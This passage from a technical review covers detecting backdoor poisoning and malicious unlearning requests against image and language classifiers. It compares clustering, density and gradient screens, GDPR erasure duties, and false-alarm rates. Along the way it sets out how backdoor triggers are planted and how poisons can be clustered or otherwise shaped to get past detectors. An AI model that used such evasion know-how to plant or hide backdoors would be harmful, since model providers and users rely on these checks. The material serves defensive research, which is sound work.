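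The experiments used nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and two kinds of trigger, a faint overlay covering the whole image and a single coloured pixel. The attacker relabelled 500 images, about 9% of the target class. The method caught 87% to 96% of those with the overlay and 84% to 100% of those with the pixel, and it wrongly flagged at most 3.2% of the clean images in that class. Activation clustering caught 6% to 97%.

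Chan and Ong then retrained the models to ignore the extracted trigger. For the single-pixel trigger, this left an average attack success rate of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for spectral signatures. However, they point out that the spectral method requires knowing the target class and the share of poisoned data, and theirs doesn't.

Both the model and the choice of label rely on the attack using one trigger and relabelling images. The backdoor attacks by Liu, Wang and colleagues and by Arazzi and colleagues don't change labels, so their images have no other original class to find.

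### Clusters and dense regions

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced the clustering method that Chan and Ong compared with theirs. It compresses the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per sample and splits each class into two groups with $k$-means. Because $k$-means always returns two groups, the provider needs a further test to tell whether one is poisoned. In the most reliable test, the provider retrains the model without one group and uses it to classify that group. If most of the group's samples get a label other than their own, the group is probably poisoned. Another test, which takes less computation, compares the sizes of the two groups, since a clean class tends to split roughly in half.

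When 10% to 33% of a class was poisoned, the method identified nearly all poisoned samples among handwritten digits and traffic signs. It also worked when a class contained several kinds of objects, or when the poison came from several classes. But it is designed for poison that makes up a sizeable minority. On the six gradients, $k$-means puts $a$, $b$ and $c$ in one group and $d$, $e$ and $f$ in the other, and a size test would not flag such an even split.

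Density clustering doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. DBSCAN, a common method, takes a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, counting itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of one another join the same cluster, along with any non-core points within the radius of a core point. DBSCAN labels the remaining points as outliers.

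With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of two points, DBSCAN finds the clusters $\{a, b, c\}$ and $\{d, e\}$ and flags $f$. With a minimum of three, it flags $d$ and $e$ as well. With a minimum of two and a radius of 7.1, all six points form one cluster and DBSCAN flags none of them. If only outliers are flagged, a group of poisons that meets the minimum can form its own cluster and escape detection, as it can under the isolated-medoid rule.

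Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, close this loophole by testing the clusters too. Their method, CCA-UD, compresses activations to two dimensions, runs DBSCAN on each class with a minimum of 20 points, and flags the outliers. For each cluster, it subtracts the average activation of a few clean samples of the class from the cluster's average, then adds the difference to the activations of clean samples from other classes. If most of those samples are then classified as the class under examination, the difference acts like a trigger, and the method flags the whole cluster.

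The test doesn't depend on cluster size. The table gives results for one attack on handwritten digits. Each value is the probability that a random poisoned sample looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Poisoned share of the class | Activation clustering | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.949 |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.999 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 1.000 |
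| 35.9% | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 1.000 |

At 55%, activation clustering separates the clean and poisoned samples but labels the clean group as poisoned. CCA-UD is accurate throughout, although Guo and colleagues set its threshold to flag about 5% of clean samples, or about 300 images in a class of 6,000.

The local outlier factor, another density score, compares how crowded a sample's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are:

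$$\text{LOF}(i) = \frac{\text{average density around the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } i}{\text{density around } i}.$$

The density around a sample is roughly one divided by its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. A factor near 1 is normal. With $k = 1$, $f$ has a factor of 7.1 and every other sample has 1.0. With $k = 2$, the factor of $f$ drops to 1.1, while those of $d$ and $e$ rise to 4.0 and 3.3. The neighbours of $f$, $d$ and $e$, are now in sparse surroundings too, so $f$ no longer looks unusual by comparison. A provider would therefore have to try several values of $k$.

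Neither density method has been used much on gradients. Guo and colleagues used DBSCAN on activations. Chen and colleagues did too, but found $k$-means faster and more accurate. None of the detectors described here uses the local outlier factor. Diakonikolas and colleagues warn that filters based on nearest neighbours work poorly in many dimensions, and a last-layer gradient can have thousands of entries, so a provider would probably have to compress the gradients first.

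### Fine-tuning data for language models

Text classifiers have labels, so the same methods apply. Chen and colleagues planted a signature in positive film reviews and labelled them negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, activation clustering found every poisoned review and flagged no clean ones. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) examines the spectral filter on models that process code, where attacks that poisoned only 1% of the data succeeded every time.

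Chhabra and colleagues tested gradients of small sets of added parameters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on four text-classification tasks after flipping 20% of the labels, and kept the 70% of samples that each method rated best. Their isolation forest did best on three tasks and tied for best on the fourth.

They also used it on Llama-2-13B, a chat model, with 900 fine-tuning prompts of ten types. They trained one isolation forest on the gradients of each type, then assigned each new prompt to the type whose forest scored it as least unusual. This identified the correct type for every test prompt on all three datasets, which suggests that a large model's gradients contain enough information to tell kinds of text apart. But no prompt was malicious, and the researchers supplied the ten types, which a provider screening free text wouldn't have.

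### Choosing a score for an unlearning request

The backdoors in these experiments already worked when the detector examined the model. Guo and colleagues counted only attacks with a success rate above 90%, and the attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested had a success rate of at least 66%. Backdoors activated by an unlearning request, such as those of Liu, Wang and colleagues and those of Arazzi and colleagues, are much weaker before the request. A model that has barely learned the trigger may process the planted images much like any others, so their activations and gradients may not stand out yet.

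This is a reason to screen the retain set again after the update and before releasing the model, when the backdoor is active and the planted images are still in the data. To screen the requested samples, the provider could compute $v$ or the clusters from the whole class at $\theta^*$ and check only the requested samples' scores. Both suggestions follow from how the methods work and still need testing.

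The table shows which arrangements of poison each score suits. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferred from the method, and the others have some experimental support on training data.

| Score | Computed from | Scattered poisons | One tight cluster | About half the class poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated medoids | Loss gradients | Suitable | Misses it* | Misses it* |
| Spectral score | Loss gradients or activations | Weak | Suitable if far from the class | Unreliable |
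| Isolation forest or length | Loss gradients | Suitable if the gradients are long* | Only if the gradients are long* | Unsuitable* |
| AGPD | Gradients of the label's score | Uncertain* | Suitable | Suitable |
| Input-gradient mixture | Loss gradients at the pixels | Unsuitable without a shared trigger* | Suitable | Uncertain* |
| Activation clustering | Activations | Unsuitable* | Suitable from roughly 15% of the class | Fails above half |
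| DBSCAN with a cluster test | Activations | Flags isolated points* | Suitable | Suitable |
| Local outlier factor | Either | Suitable if the neighbours are close together* | Only if $k$ is at least the cluster's size* | Unsuitable* |

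## False alarms, missed attacks and how to test a screen

A provider choosing among these scores needs to know how many harmful requests each would miss and how many honest ones it would flag. The experiments on gradient scores don't measure either for unlearning requests. The closest evidence comes from checks that compare submitted images with stored ones.

### Six checks on submitted images

The full-access attack by Huang and colleagues, using requests for images from outside the training set, cut test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. An attacker who could only query the model's loss lowered it to 8.5% and 1.3%. These are the lowest accuracies over several sets of starting images and attack settings. Small requests worked less reliably. On ImageNet, full-access requests of 10 images lowered test accuracy by an average of 35 points (standard deviation 35), while requests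 of 100 images lowered it by 88 points.

A provider that rejects every file that isn't an exact copy of a training image could turn away honest people, who may only have a re-saved version. Saving an image as a JPEG slightly changes its pixels. Huang and colleagues therefore tried six checks that tolerate small differences. Each measures how far a submitted image is from the stored ones and rejects the image if the distance is above a threshold.

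| Check | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Average hash | Which cells of a shrunken grey copy are brighter than average |
| Difference hash | Which cells are brighter than the cell next to them |
| Perceptual hash | Which coarse patterns of light and dark are strong, using a cosine transform |
| Wavelet hash | The same, using a wavelet transform |
| LPIPS | How a trained image network responds to the two images |
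| Pixel distance | The pixel values themselves |

None of the six checks uses gradients. Huang and colleagues started from 100 CIFAR images and used JPEG copies at several quality settings to represent honest requests and the attacker's altered versions as the harmful ones. They scored each check by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful image gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest one.

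Most checks scored above 0.7 when the attacker could change the images without limit, and LPIPS was highly effective. Keeping the changes small weakened the attack only slightly, but most scores dropped well below 0.5 and LPIPS became the weakest check. Pixel distance also failed against the small changes.

Huang and colleagues didn't choose a threshold, so they don't report how many valid requests each check would reject. When the AUROC is below 0.5, a threshold can reject as large a share of valid requests as of harmful ones. Suppose three honest copies lie at distances 2, 4 and 6 from their originals, and three harmful versions at 1, 3 and 5, which gives an AUROC of 0.33. A threshold that catches two of the harmful images also rejects two of the honest ones, and a threshold that catches all three rejects every honest one too. Rejecting small distances instead doesn't help, because it would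 reject people who submit the exact original.

A gradient check might do better against this attack. In these experiments, any request to unlearn fewer than 128 images led to a single update step, and the step size was the same for honest and harmful requests. After an honest request to unlearn 100 CIFAR-10 images, test accuracy was 88.3%. A harmful request of the same size lowered accuracy by about 81 points more. The harmful images' combined gradient must have been much longer than that of the honest ones, or pointed in a far more damaging direction. A provider could measure the gradient's length before the update, but Huang and colleagues didn't report it.

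They also suggest that providers that keep their training images find the stored image closest to each submitted one and unlearn that one instead, so the attacker's alterations never reach the model. An attacker can still choose which genuine images to submit. Among 3,000 random selections of ten training images, the worst raised the error on the remaining data to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal selection. An honest person could also send that selection, since it came up by chance.

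### Why rare data looks suspicious

Some honest samples affect a model more than others. *FUNU* (Li, Ye and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a shop's recommender system. Ten other customers have bought much the same things as Amy, but nobody has bought the same things as Bob. Deleting Amy's records barely changes the model because the other ten customers' records contain the same patterns, while deleting Bob's changes it more.

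FUNU uses this to save work. It represents each sample by the values that enter the last layer and compares samples by cosine similarity. If a sample in the request has enough close neighbours of its own class in the retain set, FUNU skips it. The method takes its cut-offs from a model trained for a single epoch, on the assumption that samples this model already classifies correctly are typical. (The printed formula for the required number of neighbours counts pairs of samples, which in a large class would be more than any sample could have. The program presumably uses a count per sample.)

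With randomly chosen requests, FUNU skipped about 56% of the samples and reduced SISA's unlearning time by 24% on average. The skipped samples still affected the model. On CIFAR-100, the model produced with FUNU correctly classified 55.4% of the images in the request, compared with 44.3% for a fully retrained model.

In *PeriUn*, Yoo, Han and colleagues (2026) studied which samples retraining affects by training image classifiers, removing 3,000 random training images and training again from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the original model classified more than 99% of its training images correctly, while the retrained model classified 92.6% of the removed images correctly. Roughly 200 of the 3,000 therefore changed from right to wrong. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, more than a third did. The original model had classified most of these images with relatively low confidence, near a decision boundary.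 Their method therefore unlearns only the lowest-confidence samples in each request.

A gradient screen tends to flag the same kinds of sample. An image near a decision boundary has a longer gradient than one the model classifies confidently, and if few others in its class resemble it, it may also be isolated. The overlap isn't complete, because FUNU measures neighbours by features, and a rare image the model has memorized can have a gradient as short as those of other images. Rare data is most likely to be flagged before the model has trained on it, as when the screen checks the replacements in a modification request before the update.

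The people whose data is in these samples have the most to gain from unlearning, since their data has the clearest effect on the model. A provider that ran both FUNU and an isolation check could skip Amy's request as unnecessary and hold Bob's as suspicious.

### The duty to act on a request

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires erasure "without undue delay" when one of its grounds applies. Withdrawn consent is a ground only if the provider has no other legal basis for keeping the data. The exceptions cover free expression, legal obligations, public health, research and legal claims. No exception depends on how unusual the data is or how little its removal would change a model. The article applies to personal data and doesn't mention trained models, so a provider also has to establish whether its model's parameters contain personal data. Either way, the stored record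 is personal data if it identifies someone.

Article 12 sets the procedure, which also applies to corrections. The provider must tell the person what it has done within one month of receiving the request. It can take two more months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it decides not to act, it must give its reasons within that same month and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court.

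The provider may refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if it can demonstrate that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because it is repetitive. An unusual gradient alone would be weak evidence, because rare but legitimate data produces one too. The provider may also ask for more information when it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. This helps against impersonators but not against an attacker who contributed the data.

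### How many flags would be right

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. Its screen detects 90% of the harmful requests and flags 5% of the honest ones. It then flags 45 harmful requests and $0.05 \times 9{,}950 \approx 498$ honest ones. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is

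$$\frac{45}{45 + 497.5} \approx 8.3\%.$$

The table varies the two error rates for the same 10,000 requests.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 45 | 498 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 50 | 498 | 9.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.45% | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 25 | 10 | 72% |

Precision improves a lot with fewer false alarms but hardly at all with perfect detection. Even at 8.3% precision, the flags are informative, because a flagged request is almost 17 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. About 0.05% of unflagged requests are harmful, compared with 0.5% of all requests.

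Nobody knows the share of harmful requests, and it probably isn't constant. A provider might receive none for a year and then hundreds in a week. If 500 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the first screen in the table would have a precision of 49%.

These rates are for whole requests, while a gradient check flags single samples. If each honest sample has a chance $f$ of a flag, independently of the others, a request for $n$ samples contains at least one flag with probability

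$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

The earlier estimate, which assumed random assignment to medoids, was that about 9% of a class would be flagged when 40% of its samples are medoids, and 18 samples in a class of 5,000 when 20% are. If flags were independent, 61% of honest requests for ten photographs would contain at least one flag in the first case, and 3.5% in the second. But one person's photographs often resemble one another, so real flags aren't independent. A provider should therefore measure the rate on whole requests, and may want to act on the share of flagged samples in a request instead of on a single flag.

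### How much data can share a gradient

A harmful sample escapes the check if its gradient is close enough to those of honest samples. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible data has nearly the same gradient as a given sample $x^*$. They had a dishonest provider in mind, one that claims to have unlearned $x^*$ by pointing to another sample that would have produced the same training step. This is called forging, and the samples that would work within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ make up the forging set:

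$$S_\varepsilon(x^*) = \{ z : \lVert g(z) - g(x^*) \rVert \le \varepsilon \}.$$

Linear regression shows why this set is small. With inputs $x$ of dimension $d$, labels $y$, parameters $w$ and loss $\tfrac12 (x^\top w - y)^2$, the gradient is

$$(x^\top w - y)\, x.$$

It always lies along the input, so a forged input has to point in nearly the same direction as the original or the opposite one. Among inputs of length up to $R$ with labels between $-R$ and $R$, the forging set fills at most a share

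$$\frac{d}{d-1} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{R^2}$$

of the space, provided the original gradient isn't zero. If the tolerance is small compared with the length of that gradient, a tighter bound shrinks like $\varepsilon^d$. For ten dimensions, $R = 1$, a gradient of length 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the tighter bound is about one part in 800 million. Dixit and colleagues obtain bounds that shrink in the same way for a network with one hidden layer.

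For smooth losses in general, they prove a bound of the form

$$\text{volume of } S_\varepsilon \le C\, \varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}.$$

Here $r$ is the largest number of independent directions in which changing the input barely changes the gradient. The more such directions, the more inputs a forger can choose from. The theorem assumes that $r$ is smaller than $d$, since otherwise every nearby input could have the same gradient. It holds only for small tolerances and covers a single training step.

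The constant $C$ weakens the theorem for images because it contains the factor $24^d$, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Even if $r$ is small, the bound excludes no part of the space unless the tolerance is about 13,000 times smaller than one of the limits the theorem places on it.

A screen that uses short gradients also gives an attacker more freedom. Gradients with respect to the output scores of a ten-class model vary in only nine independent directions, so for a CIFAR-10 image $r$ is at least 3,063 and the exponent is at most 4.5. This means a great many different images lead to the same predicted probabilities. Longer gradients from inner layers should leave an attacker less freedom, but they take more computation.

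Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger has to use highly atypical data, which statistical tests could find. Their bounds show that a random sample is unlikely to match a given gradient, but not that the samples that do match look unusual. For a smooth loss, the forging set always includes a small region around $x^*$, so it can contain an ordinary photograph with one pixel slightly changed. Although matching samples are rare, they aren't necessarily hard to construct. Dixit and colleagues note that a forger can do so by solving the equations, and that earlier work constructed matching batches with high precision.

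Evading an isolation check is also easier than forging. The attacker only needs a gradient close to that of some other sample in the class, possibly another poisoned one, rather than a match to one particular gradient. Most honest samples in a well-trained model have gradients near zero, so any sample the model fits well is close to thousands of others. Evasion is difficult because the harmful samples must still move the model where the attacker wants. The bounds don't address how often an attacker can do both.

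Their results for batches apply to checks on the average gradient of a request. Replacing one sample in a batch of $B$ changes the average by $1/B$ of the difference between the old and new samples' gradients. With a large enough batch, any replacement falls within the tolerance, so checking the average would miss a single harmful sample in a large request.

### Testing a screen before relying on it

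A test needs realistic honest requests as well as attacks. The honest requests should include everything one contributor supplied, re-saved copies like those of Huang and colleagues, and genuine corrections, because random training samples are easier to handle. The provider chooses the threshold using some of the honest requests, for example so that the screen flags 1% of them, and then measures the rates of false alarms and missed attacks on other requests.

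Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative than AUROC. A screen that always recognizes half of the attacks and ranks the other half no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.75, and it detects about half of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. A second screen might score attacks slightly higher than honest requests on average, with both groups' scores following bell curves of equal width. It can have the same AUROC but detect only 9% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

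Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a screen flags 10 of 1,000 honest requests, its true false alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the example above, precision would be roughly 50% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher one. If the screen detects 36 of 40 attacks, its true detection rate could be between 76% and 97%.

An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a group that the screen flags far more often than others. Suppose 2% of a hospital's honest requests come from patients with rare conditions. If the screen flags 60% of these and 3.9% of the rest, the overall rate is about 5%. The provider should report the rate separately for small classes and for any identifiable minority. FUNU and PeriUn suggest two more groups to test: the samples with the fewest close neighbours and those that the model classifies with the least confidence.

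The attacks in the final test should differ from those the provider used to choose the layer, the threshold and the number of medoids. A screen tuned to corrections that target one photograph may fail against requests that lower accuracy in general. New attacks also remove old limitations. For example, the attack in *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* doesn't require the attacker to fix the target in advance.

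At least one attacker in the test should know the check and try to get past it, for instance with poisons that form a cluster. The provider should report the detection rate together with the damage done by the attacks that get through, because evading a check can weaken an attack, though it did so only slightly in the tests of image checks. Keeping the unlearning method secret offers little protection. When Huang and colleagues prepared requests of 20 images for one version of gradient ascent and submitted them to a model that used a different version, the largest accuracy drops were still between 91 and 94 points. Hiding the model helped more. Requests of 10 images prepared on a substitute model lowered accuracy on the retained data by 48 points on average, while requests of 100 images lowered it by less than 4.

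The test should also measure the model after it unlearns honest and harmful requests, with and without the screen. Removing the same number of samples at random shows whether the screen's choices matter. Damage should be judged against the results of honest requests. After honest requests for 10 images, the CIFAR-10 model of Huang and colleagues had an average test accuracy of 86.9%, with a spread of 3.9 points. For 100 images, the spread was only 0.2 points. A four-point drop could therefore be ordinary after a request for 10 images but a clear warning after a request for 100. Accuracy on ordinary inputs also doesn't reveal the loss of robustness that Zhao and colleagues found, so the model needs a separate test with adversarial inputs.

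A screen needs computation for each request, storage for originals or gradients, and people's time. FUNU's similarity check took about four seconds each time requests arrived, but it relies on a table of distances between all pairs of training samples, which takes 10 gigabytes for 50,000 images at four bytes per distance. Reviewing the 543 flags in the first base-rate example at ten minutes each would take about 90 hours. By comparison, Huang and colleagues took about 72 seconds on one graphics processor to prepare a full-access attack on the CIFAR-10 model.

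### Holding a flagged request or refusing it

If the provider in the first base-rate example refused every flagged request, it would turn away 498 honest people to stop 45 harmful requests. Suppose it instead holds flagged requests for review, and the reviewers recognize 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest ones. The reviewers would stop 36 harmful requests and turn away 25 honest people. Nine more harmful requests would get through, but the other 473 honest people would have their requests granted after a delay.

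Those review rates are invented, and a reviewer couldn't reach them just by looking at the images, because many attacks make changes that people can hardly see. A reviewer would need the original samples, the requester's earlier requests, and the result of carrying out the request on a copy of the model. The review also has to be finished within the month that Article 12 allows, because a backlog of false alarms may not justify an extension.

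A provider that holds a request can still delete the stored records immediately and delay only the change to the model. For a removal request, it can unlearn its own stored copies instead of the uploaded files. For a modification request, it can leave out only the suspicious replacements.

That compromise isn't available when a flagged request asks to delete genuine samples, but the provider could collect such requests and carry them out together in a monthly retrain instead of applying gradient ascent to each. This avoids the damage that a single badly scaled update can do. An attack could still work through the choice of samples alone, so the provider has to test the retrained model before releasing it.

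An attacker who sends many small requests could also learn from the answers what the screen lets through, because Article 12 requires the provider to explain a refusal. If the provider updates the model on a fixed schedule for everyone, a request held for review looks the same from outside as any other until the review ends.
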